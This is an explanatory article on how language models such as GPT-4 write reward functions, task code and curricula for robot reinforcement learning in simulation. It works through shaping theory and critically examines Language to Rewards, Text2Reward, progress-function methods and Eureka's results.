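# Language models that generate robot tasks, reward functions and curricula in simulation

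## What has to be written before a robot can learn in simulation

Researchers train many robots in simulation before using them in the real world. A simulator computes, many times per simulated second, how a robot and the objects around it move and touch. A simulated robot can fail without breaking anything and practise faster than real time. But the simulator supplies only the physics, so someone still has to write down which objects are present, what the robot should achieve, how a program can tell that it has succeeded, and what progress to reward along the way. For most of the field's history, researchers wrote all of this by hand, one task at a time. Since 2023, they have given much of this work to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can write code as well as prose.

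Opening a drawer with a robot arm is a standard benchmark task. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) included it among the 29 tasks used to test a system in which a language model writes rewards. Before the arm can start to learn, someone has to specify seven things.

| What to specify | For the drawer |
|---|---|
| Scene | The arm and the cabinet, with their shapes, weights, friction and positions |
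| Start states | The arm's pose and the drawer's position when an attempt begins |
| Actions | Nine numbers at every step, which drive the arm and its gripper |
| Success test | Whether the drawer's position exceeds 0.39 on the simulator's scale |
| Reward | A number at every step, for instance a higher one as the hand nears the handle |
| Training method | A learning algorithm and its settings |
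| Variations | Changes in friction, weight or appearance between attempts, so that the arm does not learn one exact drawer (domain randomization) |

Training produces a policy, which is a program (usually a neural network) that maps what the robot senses to what it does. Here the policy takes in 23 numbers and outputs nine. Even in a task this small, the description may not match the code. In the benchmark's one-line description, the goal is to open "the cabinet door", but the code measures how far a drawer has slid.

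### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning a policy improves by trial and error against a numerical score. The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (for the drawer, the angles and speeds of the joints and the position of the drawer), a set of actions, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once the robot takes a given action in a given state. To these the designer adds a distribution of start states, a reward function r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. One attempt produces a trajectory of states and actions, and its discounted return is

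G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The discount makes early rewards count for more than late ones: at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value, and at γ = 0.8 it keeps practically none.

Because the return is a sum, a small reward given at every step can outweigh a large one given once. Suppose a designer gives an arm 0.5 for each step it holds a drawer's handle, intending this to lead it toward opening the drawer, which earns 100 once and ends the attempt. Without discounting, an arm that grips the handle for 500 steps and never pulls collects 250, more than it would get by opening the drawer promptly.

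The obvious reward for the drawer is the success test itself, 1 if the drawer is open and 0 otherwise. Such a sparse reward matches the goal exactly but is hard to learn from. An untrained policy moves the joints more or less at random, so it has to reach the handle, close the gripper and pull by luck before it scores its first point. Until then every attempt scores zero, and the reward doesn't distinguish a near miss from an attempt that never came close. The severity of the problem depends on the size of the task. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a grid world to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With only the sparse reward, the agents succeeded in 99.8% of attempts on a 5×5 grid but 2.3% on an 8×8 grid, although the steps of the task were the same. When a language model wrote intermediate rewards and revised them, success on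 the larger grid reached 97.6%.

Those intermediate rewards are an attempt at a dense reward, which scores partial progress at every step. For a comparison system in their drawer experiment, Ma and colleagues wrote two such terms: the negative distance between the hand and the handle, and the negative distance between the drawer's position and its target. Even clumsy movements then provide information, because some bring the hand closer to the handle than others. But someone has to decide how much moving the hand a centimetre closer should count relative to moving the drawer a centimetre, and whether the score should rise evenly or more steeply near the handle. If the hand term dominates, the arm may stop at the handle and leave the drawer shut.

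### What potential-based shaping guarantees

Reward shaping adds a bonus to an existing reward to guide learning, and it can change which behaviour is best. Klassen (2016), a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates this with a bicycle on a short road. Each move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. With a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, a forward move earns +2 and a backward move still earns −1. Each round trip back and forth then earns 1 point, so without discounting, repeating it forever earns more than any finite reward for reaching the goal. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. It drove in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

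Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the bonus and gave a form that avoids them. Assign every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pay for a move from s to s′ the bonus

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

On the bicycle's road, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 add 3 for a step forward and subtract 3 for a step backward, so rocking back and forth loses 2 per round trip. For the drawer, Φ could be the distance it has slid out, so that pulling it earns a bonus and pushing it back removes that bonus. In the sum of discounted bonuses over an attempt, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. If the final state has potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the policy has no influence on the start state s₀. The return of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best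 policy stays the best and near-optimal ones stay near-optimal. Any other kind of bonus changes the best policy in at least one task.

The guarantee covers which policy is optimal, but not how fast a robot learns it. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the optimal value of each state, the highest expected return obtainable from there, but anyone who had those values would already have solved the task. In practice designers use rough stand-ins such as the distance to the goal. Many skip the potential form and use Φ itself as the reward. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two on a walking robot. The direct form rewards the current value of Φ at each step, and the potential form rewards improvement in Φ. Under the direct form, a robot keeps receiving reward for as long as a drawer stays half open. Rewards from language models generally lack the guarantee too. Wang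 and colleagues say this of their own rewards, and add that even a one-time bonus for a milestone may change which behaviour gets the most reward overall.

### Learning from demonstrations

A robot can also learn without a reward. In imitation learning, the training data are demonstrations, which are recordings of successful attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the policy until it produces the demonstrated action in each recorded situation. With a few hundred recorded drawer openings, the robot doesn't have to discover the reach, the grip and the pull through random exploration, because the recordings already contain them. The hard part is now collecting the demonstrations. A person can steer the arm by remote control, which is slow. In simulation, a hand-written program can do it instead, since it can read the exact position of the handle, but somebody has to write that program. A policy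 trained this way may also fail when a small error leads to a situation the recordings don't cover.

A hybrid called inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. Ma and colleagues object that expert data are expensive to collect and that people cannot interpret the inferred reward function. Whichever way the arm learns, the scene, the start states and the success test still have to be written. In imitation learning, the success test separates usable recordings from failed ones.

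### The reward design problem

For reinforcement learning, choosing the reward is an optimization problem with a second optimization problem inside it. Let M be the simulated world without a reward, 𝓡 the set of possible reward functions, A the learning algorithm, which takes a reward function and returns a policy trained on it in M, and F the task metric, the fixed score by which researchers judge the finished policy. In the form that Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, give it, the reward design problem asks for

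R* = arg max F(A(R)), over all R in 𝓡.

For the drawer, searching for a reward means writing one, training an arm on it, counting how often the drawer passes 0.39, then changing the reward and starting again. Nobody can compute F(A(R)) by reading the code of R, so each candidate requires training a policy, which Li and colleagues say takes hours for robotic control tasks. The formula also treats F as fixed, so if the success test has a gap, a better search will find rewards that exploit it, a problem called specification gaming.

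People mostly design rewards by trial and error. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of respondents had done so and 89% called their own rewards sub-optimal. The survey, reported in 2023 by Booth, Knox and colleagues in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, covered only 24 expert practitioners, so the 92% is 22 people. The 89% cannot be a share of the same 24, since 21 people would make 88%, and Ma and colleagues do not say how many people it is based on. The survey is decent evidence that trial and error is common, but weak evidence of how much harm it does.

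Alongside it, Booth and colleagues ran an experiment in which 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, had an hour to train an agent in a grid world called Hungry Thirsty. The agent should eat as often as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and food and water lie in different corners. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, yet 53% of the participants submitted a reward whose best policy did not match the task. One of them assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and −1 to being both. These numbers rank the situations sensibly, but the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, because 0.3 per step adds up. Most participants (83%) reasoned this way, judging how good each situation was and forgetting that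 the algorithm maximizes a sum.

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward can suit one training set-up and fail in another. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did with them, once at γ = 0.99 and once at γ = 0.8, and the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07). So the A in the formula matters as much as the R. All these results come from one toy domain and a one-hour session. A robotics team with weeks to spend may well do better, though it also has to choose far more than four numbers.

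### Searching for rewards before language models

The idea of automating the search for a reward function is older than language models. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) introduced the Hungry Thirsty world and exhaustively tested 3,240 reward functions in it. Agents scored one point of fitness for every step on which they were not hungry. Many reward functions produced higher fitness than the one that simply rewarded not being hungry. The best one penalized being both hungry and thirsty only 0.04 more than being hungry alone, although drinking doesn't directly add to fitness. A much larger penalty for thirst lowered fitness because the agent then pursued water at the expense of food.

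Exhaustive search is practical for four numbers but for little more. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) instead used genetic programming, which keeps a population of small programs, scores them, and varies the best to make the next generation. Given the same two inputs, hunger and thirst, the evolved reward beat the best of the 3,240. Adding the agent's position as an input improved it slightly, and adding up to four meaningless inputs slowed the search only a little. In a fuller account the same year, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) argued that the method might help most where environments differ or change, or where the agent has little time to learn. Niekum's search ranged over whole programs, so it does not fit Ma and colleagues' later description of the early evolutionary work as tuning parameters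 inside ready-made templates. But the search had no prior knowledge of the task. A randomly assembled program does not take into account that drawers have handles, whereas a language model given the simulator's code can write a plausible drawer reward on its first attempt.

Even plausible rewards need testing, and a new kind of simulator made that testing practical. It runs thousands of copies of a scene at once on graphics processors, so a policy gathers experience from all of them. Ma and colleagues used one of these simulators, Isaac Gym, and reported that it speeds up policy learning by up to three orders of magnitude.

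Language models now write four things that researchers used to write by hand. They write rewards, as in Eureka, and task code, which places the cabinet, states the goal and tests whether the drawer is open. In some systems they write whole pipelines, from proposing that a robot learn to open drawers to producing a trained policy. They also write curricula or randomization ranges, which set how much harder the drawer becomes to open as the arm improves and how widely its friction and weight vary during training.

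## Writing a reward function from an instruction in one pass

The simplest way to design a reward with a language model is to have the model write it in one pass. The model receives a person's instruction, such as "open the drawer", and a description of what the simulator can measure, then writes reward code. It gets no training results, so it proposes a reward R without seeing the score F(A(R)). Two systems from 2023 established this approach, and they differ mainly in how much of the reward the language model is allowed to write.

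### Language to Rewards: filling in a template

Language models can describe a movement well in words but know little about joint commands. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, used rewards to bridge the gap, since instructions and rewards both describe outcomes. The team, at Google DeepMind, wrote a small set of reward terms by hand and had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, choose among them and fill in the numbers. Every reward has the form

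R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Each residual rᵢ measures the gap between the current state and a target ψᵢ, such as a desired torso height for the robot. The function nᵢ turns the gap into a penalty (its square, in the experiments), and wᵢ is a weight. The reward reaches its maximum of zero when every gap is zero. The researchers preset the weights, while GPT-4 sets the targets and can switch a term off.

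GPT-4 gets two prompts in turn. The first contains a plain-English template with blanks, which GPT-4 fills in for the given instruction. For a robot hand, one line of the template specifies which object the palm should move close to, and another specifies whether a drawer or faucet should be open or closed. GPT-4 then turns the completed description into code, using a second prompt that lists the functions that set reward terms, gives one example answer to show the format, and includes a rule against inventing new functions. For "Open the drawer", GPT-4 wrote two reward calls, one for a small distance between the palm and the drawer handle and one for a drawer joint at 1, meaning fully open.

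A model-predictive controller then uses the reward function directly, without training a policy. It plans a sequence of actions that should collect the most reward, sends the current one to the robot, and plans again from the new state. A person can therefore watch the result in real time and correct it. In one demonstration, four successive instructions got a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk. However, the controller needs a simulation running alongside the robot, whereas a trained policy needs only its inputs.

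The default weights are 5 for the distance and 10 for the joint. With the palm 0.2 metres from the handle and the drawer shut, the reward is −5 × 0.2² − 10 × 1² = −10.2. Moving the palm closer raises the reward toward −10, and sliding the drawer open raises it toward 0. If GPT-4 leaves out the distance term, the reward stays at −10 until the hand happens to move the drawer, so the controller gets no guidance toward the handle. GPT-4 often made this mistake when Yu and colleagues removed the first prompt and asked for code directly.

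Yu and colleagues tested the full system on 17 simulated tasks, nine for the four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a five-fingered hand. Some instructions needed interpretation. For example, the system had to make the robot face east when told that it was early morning and that the robot should head towards the sun. For each task GPT-4 produced 10 reward programs, and the controller ran each one 50 times. They report that the system solved 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for Code-as-Policies, an earlier method in which the language model calls ready-made movements instead of setting rewards. The full system had a clearly higher success rate on 11 of the 17 tasks and a similar one on the rest. The 90% and 50% figures are shares of tasks, and the pass rate they plot counts a task as solved if the best of a system's N programs succeeds, so running only the first program could give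 worse results.

The paper demonstrates pushing and grasping on a real arm but gives no success rates. These demonstrations first required a hand-written term for slow, steady motion, because the controller had produced movements the hardware could not perform.

### Text2Reward: writing the reward freely

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) dropped the fixed set of terms. Its prompt describes the simulator as a compact set of Python classes, which list what a reward can read: the gripper's position, how far the drawer has slid and how far it should slide, points on the surface of the handle, and a function that checks whether the gripper holds an object. The prompt also names the usual ingredients of a manipulation reward and suggests writing stages with if-else statements. GPT-4 then writes a complete dense reward, which can take any form. The zero-shot prompt contains no finished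 reward, while the few-shot prompt includes one verified reward from the most similar other task in a library.

The only automatic feedback comes from running the code. If it crashes, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again. Without this repair step, Xie and colleagues found errors in 13 of 100 zero-shot functions and 10 of 100 few-shot ones. Most errors involved attributes that belonged to a different class or did not exist. Repair brought the error rate close to zero, but it doesn't catch code that runs and rewards the wrong thing.

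A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the reward. Training took between half an hour and ten hours per task. The manipulation tests covered ten tasks from the benchmark MetaWorld and seven from ManiSkill2, both of which come with dense rewards that experts wrote and tuned. On 13 of the 17 tasks, the generated rewards roughly matched or beat the expert rewards in success rate and speed of learning. Xie and colleagues show these results mainly as learning curves, so exact success rates are hard to compare with later work. They also chose the training settings that worked best with the expert rewards and used the same settings for the generated ones. This probably understates how well the generated rewards can perform, because Booth and colleagues found that a reward can do well in one training set-up and badly in another.

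Simulated legged robots performed six new movements, including a back flip and waving one leg, with success rates of 94% to 100% over 100 attempts per movement. There were no expert rewards to compare with, and Xie and colleagues judged success themselves from videos. Their policies also picked up and stacked cubes on a real arm, but they published no success rates for those tasks.

A user can also comment on the result, though the method is then no longer one-pass. In a task where the robot had to stack one cube on another, it placed the cube after the first round but never let go. The first comment was that it should release the cube after stacking it, and GPT-4 added a bonus for releasing and a penalty for holding on. A second comment asked for a denser reward. Over the two rounds, success rose from zero to nearly 100% when the first reward came from the few-shot version, but rose much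 less when it came from the zero-shot version. Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves, based only on what an ordinary user would see, which was the video and the learning curve.

### A staged reward for the drawer

The few-shot rewards mostly follow one plan: pay for reaching the object, pay for grasping it, and pay for moving it only while the gripper holds it. For the drawer from the previous section, let d be the distance from hand to handle in metres and q the drawer's position. Let g be 1 if the gripper holds the handle and 0 otherwise. A reward in this style is

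R = 5 if q > 0.39, and otherwise R = (1 − tanh 5d) + g · (1 + 2q/0.39).

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the reaching term increases fastest near the handle. The weights are 1 for reaching, 1 for grasping and 2 for pulling.

| Term | Hand 20 cm away, drawer shut | Hand 2 cm away and gripping, drawer half open |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Grasp | 0 | 1.00 |
| Pull | 0 | 1.00 |
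| Total | 0.24 | 2.90 |

Before success, the total reward for a step cannot exceed 4, so the reward of 5 for success is the highest available in a single step. Success gives the most reward over a whole attempt only if the attempt continues afterward. If the attempt ends at success, holding the drawer half open for two steps gives more (5.80), which is the same problem as gripping the handle and never pulling.

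Requiring a grip also rules out other ways of doing the task. Xie and colleagues found that zero-shot rewards made it easier to turn on a faucet because they let the robot push the handle from one side.

GPT-4's zero-shot reward for ManiSkill2's drawer task had no stages. It summed a distance penalty, 0.4 times the drawer's position relative to its target, a penalty for large actions, and a bonus of 1 whenever the handle was still, even if the drawer was shut. Suppose the target is 0.3 metres, a pull takes ten steps and γ is 0.95. Pulling then loses about 8 points of discounted bonus and gains at most 2.4 for the open drawer, so the arm gets more reward by leaving it shut, unless it pulls slowly enough for the code to count the handle as still. Training can still succeed with such a bonus. The published zero-shot reward for a cabinet door contains the same one, and Xie and colleagues show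 a robot opening the door after zero-shot training.

### Templates against free code

A template leaves less for the language model to do. Because GPT-4 may only call listed functions, it cannot refer to an attribute that doesn't exist, and the researchers have already balanced the weights. But templates also limit the range of tasks the model can specify. Yu and colleagues' template for the hand names only a few objects, each type of robot needs a new template, and the reward cannot change over time, so it cannot have separate stages. They said the preset terms trade flexibility for stability.

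When Xie and colleagues adapted the Language to Rewards prompt to their own tasks, it could handle only two from ManiSkill2, because it represents each object as a single point, which is not enough for a chair or a curved handle. They then removed every if-else statement from the expert-written rewards, leaving plain sums with no separate stages. Policies trained on these sums matched the zero-shot results on three simpler tasks and failed on three harder ones, so stages matter even when an expert has written the terms. Neither test evaluates the original Language to Rewards system, which used a controller that replans at every step. Ma and colleagues also used an adapted version when they compared it with Eureka.

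Free-form reward code needs good weights, and GPT-4 probably did not find them by itself. In the cube-picking task, the few-shot reward beat the expert's with a similar structure but different weights, which Xie and colleagues took as a sign that language models can tune such numbers. But the few-shot reward gives 2.25 for success and 0.25 for a grasp, the same values as in the expert reward for lifting a cube. The few-shot reward for lifting likewise uses the 5 and 1 from the expert reward for picking. GPT-4 most likely copied these numbers from the example in its prompt. If so, the few-shot results depend partly on experts having already solved a similar task.

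### Progress functions

A more recent approach has the language model write only a progress function, which takes the simulator's state and returns a rough measure of how close the task is to completion. For the drawer, this could be how far it has slid out. The same fixed rule then converts progress into reward for every task.

*Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett et al., 2024) introduces ProgressCounts, a system that divides the range of progress into about 1,000 bins and counts how often training has visited each one. It then adds a bonus proportional to 1/√count to the sparse reward, so the bonus for a bin's 100th visit is a tenth of the bonus for its first. If a robot arm keeps holding a drawer half open, its bonus shrinks, but it still gets a large bonus for moving the drawer to a position it has rarely reached.

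With GPT-4 Turbo writing the progress functions, the average success rate on 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands was 0.59, somewhat higher than with Eureka or the benchmark's expert-written rewards. Using the same progress values directly as the reward gave 0.45, although that figure comes from one training run per task and the 0.59 from five. Success varied widely between tasks, with nine reaching 0.90 or more and six staying at 0.07 or below. GPT-4 Turbo again had trouble with numbers. When it had to choose the bins itself, it misjudged the range of several quantities, and success at swinging a cup fell from 0.97 to zero. The method is not strictly one-pass, because it trains a policy on each of four progress functions and keeps the best, though no result goes back to the language model.

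*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a single exchange with GPT-4o. GPT-4o splits the task into subtasks such as "grasp object", writes code that detects the current subtask from the state, and writes a progress function Φ for the whole task. The reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) plus a bonus for success. The difference term is the potential-based form of Ng, Harada and Russell, so even a poor progress function leaves the best policy unchanged. With the staged drawer reward as Φ and γ = 0.99, holding the drawer half open gives −0.029 per step, compared with 2.90 when the staged reward is used directly.

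They compared this method with Text2Reward, expert rewards, and a method that uses the language model only for planning, on MetaWorld and a newer version of ManiSkill. On two long tasks, including standing a peg upright, the comparison methods stayed below 15% success, while the new method came close to 100%. When they used Φ directly as the reward, the score kept rising during training but the success rate rose and then fell, because some failed attempts collected a high reward. The policy also receives a numerical encoding of the current subtask's name, which sped up learning, so the reward does not account for the whole gain.

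*ARM-FM* (2025) makes the stages explicit in another way, by having a language model write a reward machine, a small diagram of stages that gives a reward when the robot moves from one to the next. In manipulation tasks, the robot made more progress with these rewards than with sparse ones.

### How reliable a single pass is now

One answer can differ a lot from the next, even when average results are good. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, found that the average generated reward fails and that it takes several runs to find the good ones. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) compared single-pass generation with search methods such as Eureka on six dexterous tasks that were new to the system. A language model that answered once, given only the simulator's code and the task description, did worse than the search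 methods, mainly on long tasks and those with fast motion. A single pass guided by an additional model of cause and effect did about as well as the search methods, so extra knowledge may be able to replace training feedback, at least on these six tasks.

*GTA-2* (2026) uses vision-language models to write manipulation skills directly, without a reward. In tests on real hardware, with 15 independent attempts at each of 14 tasks, 154 of the 210 generated skills (73%) worked without any feedback. Pouring and sweeping needed more correction than moving objects.

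It is unclear how much better the newest language models would do. Yu, Xie, Sarukkai, Zhang and their colleagues all used versions of GPT-4, which are far behind the models of late 2026. Newer models probably make fewer coding errors and omit fewer terms. Poorly chosen weights are harder to fix with a newer model, because the right weights depend on the learning algorithm and its settings as well as the task, and the model has to predict how these interact without results from a training run.

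## Searching for better rewards with training feedback

A one-pass system writes a reward without testing how well a robot learns from it. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues built at NVIDIA and three universities, trains a policy on every working reward that GPT-4 writes, then sends the results back to GPT-4.

### The search loop

Eureka needs a short task description, the simulator's source code and the task metric F. A script extracts only the code that computes the robot's observations, which keeps the prompt short and leaves out any existing reward. The prompt includes general advice, such as scaling terms to a fixed range, and an instruction for GPT-4 to return each reward term's value along with the total. It contains no reward template or finished example.

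One run of the search has four steps, which repeat for five rounds:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, each independently from the same prompt.
2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains one policy on each function that runs, and the task metric scores the policies.
3. Eureka picks the function with the best score and summarizes how its terms changed during training.
4. GPT-4 receives that function and the summary, and the next 16 functions are modifications of it.

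The search returns the best reward function from any round. Ma and colleagues run the whole search five times because one that starts from a poor reward function can get stuck on similar ones.

Each round starts from the best reward of the previous round, even if an earlier reward scored higher. GPT-4 receives only that reward and its summary, so the other 15 results do not affect later rounds. This is partly because the 2023 model could take in only a limited amount of text.

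The full procedure needs up to 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 policy trainings per task, or 11,600 for the 29 tasks in the experiments. The true number is somewhat lower because code that crashes needs no training. Each of the five runs per task took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, so a task could take up to five days. Later systems try to reach similar results with fewer trainings.

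Sampling 16 functions at once also makes it likely that at least one will run. If only 30% of GPT-4's functions run, the chance that all 16 fail is 0.7¹⁶, about 0.3%. But if only 5% run, perhaps because the simulator's code is confusing, that chance rises to 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. Ma and colleagues found at least one working function among the first 16 in every environment they tried.

### How GPT-4 edits a reward

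Ma and colleagues illustrate the edits with a simulated hand that must turn an object to a target orientation. In the table, e is the orientation error, d is the smallest distance between the fingertips and the object, and ω is the speed at which the object spins.

| Part of the reward | Before | After | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | exp(−20e) | exp(−30e) | Changed constant |
| Distance | d | exp(−10d), at most 1 | Changed functional form |
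| Spin penalty | None | exp(−5(ω − 0.5)) if ω > 0.5, otherwise 0 | New term |
| Total | Orientation + distance | 0.5 × orientation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × spin penalty | New weights |

The first edit makes the orientation term stricter. At an error of 0.05, its value falls from 0.37 to 0.22, so the hand has to align the object more closely to get the same reward. The second edit fixes the distance term, which had rewarded the hand for moving its fingers away from the object. The old term rose from 0.02 with a finger 2 cm from the object to 0.10 at 10 cm, while the new one falls from 0.82 to 0.37 over the same range.

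The third edit introduces a mistake. Its penalty for spinning shrinks with speed when it should grow, falling from 0.61 at ω = 0.6 to 0.007 at ω = 1.5, so fast spinning is hardly penalized. A full transcript for the same hand contains a penalty with the same flaw. Adding it was the only change to the reward in that round, and the best score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 consecutive successes.

Part of that rise may be luck, because the search trains only one policy per candidate. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on the same Eureka reward for this task with five random seeds, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 1. With that much noise, the highest-scoring of 16 equally good rewards would score about 1.8 points above their true average. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem in their published results by training five new policies on each final reward,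 but some edits probably still survive the search by chance.

### Reward reflection

The summary that GPT-4 receives is called reward reflection. It lists the value of every reward term and of the task metric at about ten points during training, along with each one's maximum, mean and minimum. The prompt also includes rules for interpreting these numbers. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward. If a term hardly changes, GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one term is much larger than the rest, GPT-4 should scale it down.

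In one example, a humanoid robot had to run as fast as possible. The reward's speed term rose from 1 to 204 during training, while its upright posture term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 reduced the imbalance by changing the speed term from exp(v) to exp(v/5), where v is the forward speed, and flattening the posture term. At a speed of 5, the speed term drops from 148 to 2.7, and the posture term's share of the two terms' sum rises from 2% to 29%. GPT-4 also added a penalty for energetic movements, and the best score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

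GPT-4's explanation of an edit can contradict the code. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues started the search from human-written rewards, including one for throwing an object from one hand to the other. The reflection showed that the rotation error had barely changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance term alone. Instead, it changed the reward from exp(−10d − 0.2θ) to exp(−12.5d − 0.1θ), where d is the distance to the target and θ is the rotation error. This halved the weight of rotation and raised that of distance. Success still rose from 33% to 64%, possibly because the task metric ignores rotation and measures only whether the object is within 0.03 of its target position. The search depends on GPT-4 producing varied, plausible edits, but GPT-4's reasons for them don't have to be right because the task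 metric selects among them.

Reflection still improved scores. When Ma and colleagues reduced the feedback to only the task metric's values, the average normalized score on the nine Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on tasks with more variables. This figure is an average over the independent runs, whereas their other results use the best run.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether repeated rounds beat a larger first round. Sampling 32 rewards at once did worse than two rounds of 16 on both sets of tasks. They conclude that iteration is indispensable. The test supports this for a small budget, but they did not compare the full five rounds with 80 rewards sampled at once.

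### Results on 29 tasks

The 29 test tasks cover ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks come with Isaac Gym and range from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. The other 20 come from the Bidexterous Manipulation benchmark, in which a pair of five-fingered Shadow Hands passes objects back and forth, opens doors or swings a cup. GPT-4 (gpt-4-0314) wrote the rewards.

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with the benchmarks' human-written rewards and with their adapted version of Language to Rewards. The adapted version used terms from the human rewards where possible and generated 80 reward samples per task in a single round. It kept up with Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole but fell far behind on tasks with robot hands. It was already behind after Eureka's first round, when both systems had tried the same number of rewards.

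Eureka's rewards did as well as or better than the human ones on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, which makes 24 of 29, or 83%. The abstract gives the same 83% as the share of tasks on which Eureka "outperforms" human experts, so that figure includes ties.

The size of the advantage depends on a measure called the human normalized score:

(Method − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|

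Each entry is the task metric of policies trained on one kind of reward. "Sparse" means training directly on the task metric, which is a true sparse reward in most of the tasks. A score of 0 means the generated reward does no better than the sparse reward, and a score of 1 means it matches the human reward. Ma and colleagues report an average improvement of 52% over the human rewards, which corresponds to a mean score of about 1.52.

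The score can become very large when the human reward is barely better than the sparse one. One of Eureka's drawer rewards scored 11.98, which alone would add 38 percentage points to the average improvement over 29 tasks. To limit such outliers, Ma and colleagues clipped each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, so the drawer adds at most 7 points. This makes the average more conservative, but the 52% still depends on the limit they chose.

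The drawer reward has two terms for bringing the gripper to the handle, each worth at most 1, and a third equal to exp(20q), where q is the drawer's position. The third term is 1 when the drawer is shut, 49 when it is half open and 2,441 when q is 0.39. A policy that stops halfway therefore misses nearly all of the reward, which greatly reduces the incentive to leave the drawer half open, the problem in the earlier examples.

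This reward had a correlation of −0.30 with the human one over the same training data. Correlations between Eureka's rewards and human rewards were mostly weak, and weaker on harder tasks. Ma and colleagues interpret the negative correlations as new design principles that may run counter to human intuition. The steep drawer term might be one such principle, but another of their examples looks more like a coding error.

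That example is a reward for turning an object in the hand, with a correlation of −0.26 and a normalized score of 1.45. Simulators commonly store an orientation as four numbers, and reversing all four signs gives the same orientation. The reward's orientation term is 1 for a perfect match with the same signs, 1.65 for a perfect match with opposite signs, and 1 when the object is half a turn away from the target. Training evidently worked despite this, but it is hard to see a principle behind these values.

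Two further tests suggest that Eureka doesn't depend on one simulator or one language model. On a humanoid running task in MuJoCo, a different simulator with differently organized code, Eureka's reward produced a speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official human-written reward. With GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, Eureka scored lower but still matched or outperformed the human-written rewards on most Isaac Gym tasks.

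### Pen spinning

The best-known demonstration is a simulated Shadow Hand that spins a pen. The policy gets a target orientation for the pen and, after reaching it, gets the next one. A fixed sequence of targets defines a spinning pattern, and each pass through the sequence is one cycle.

Ma and colleagues trained the policy in two stages. First, Eureka searched for a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and a policy learned this general skill. They then continued training the same policy with the same reward on the fixed sequence of targets. The resulting policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row. Neither a policy trained only in the first stage nor one trained on the sequence from scratch could complete a single cycle.

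People designed this curriculum, and GPT-4 wrote the reward. The comparison shows that the reward needed the curriculum. Ma and colleagues do not report training with a human-written reward through the same two stages, so it is unclear whether the curriculum would also have worked with one. They therefore report no direct test of their claim that manual reward engineering could not previously solve such tasks.

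### How far the human-level claim holds

Eureka had an important and unfair advantage in this comparison because it could test up to 400 candidates per task against the same metric later used to evaluate it. The human rewards were taken unchanged from the benchmarks. They were probably written with some trial and error, since one of the published rewards is full of disabled lines from earlier attempts, but nobody ran an automated search on them.

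The experiment that started Eureka from human rewards indicates that its search can improve them greatly. One task was to hold a kettle in one hand and a bucket in the other, and bring the kettle's spout to the bucket. The success rate was 11% with the human reward and 91% after one round of Eureka. GPT-4 kept the same reward terms but changed their weights. It raised the weight on the distance between spout and bucket from 2 to 10, and cut the penalties for fingers away from the handles to between a fifth and a third of their former strength. Across all the tasks Ma and colleagues selected for this experiment, Eureka started from the human reward did better than both the human reward alone and ordinary Eureka. They suggest that people know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that the human rewards needed more tuning.

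The training settings, by contrast, may have favored the human rewards, because Ma and colleagues used settings that the benchmark designers had tuned for those rewards. Eureka's rewards might have scored higher with settings tuned for them. But the search selected rewards that worked under the existing settings, which gave Eureka a chance to adapt to them.

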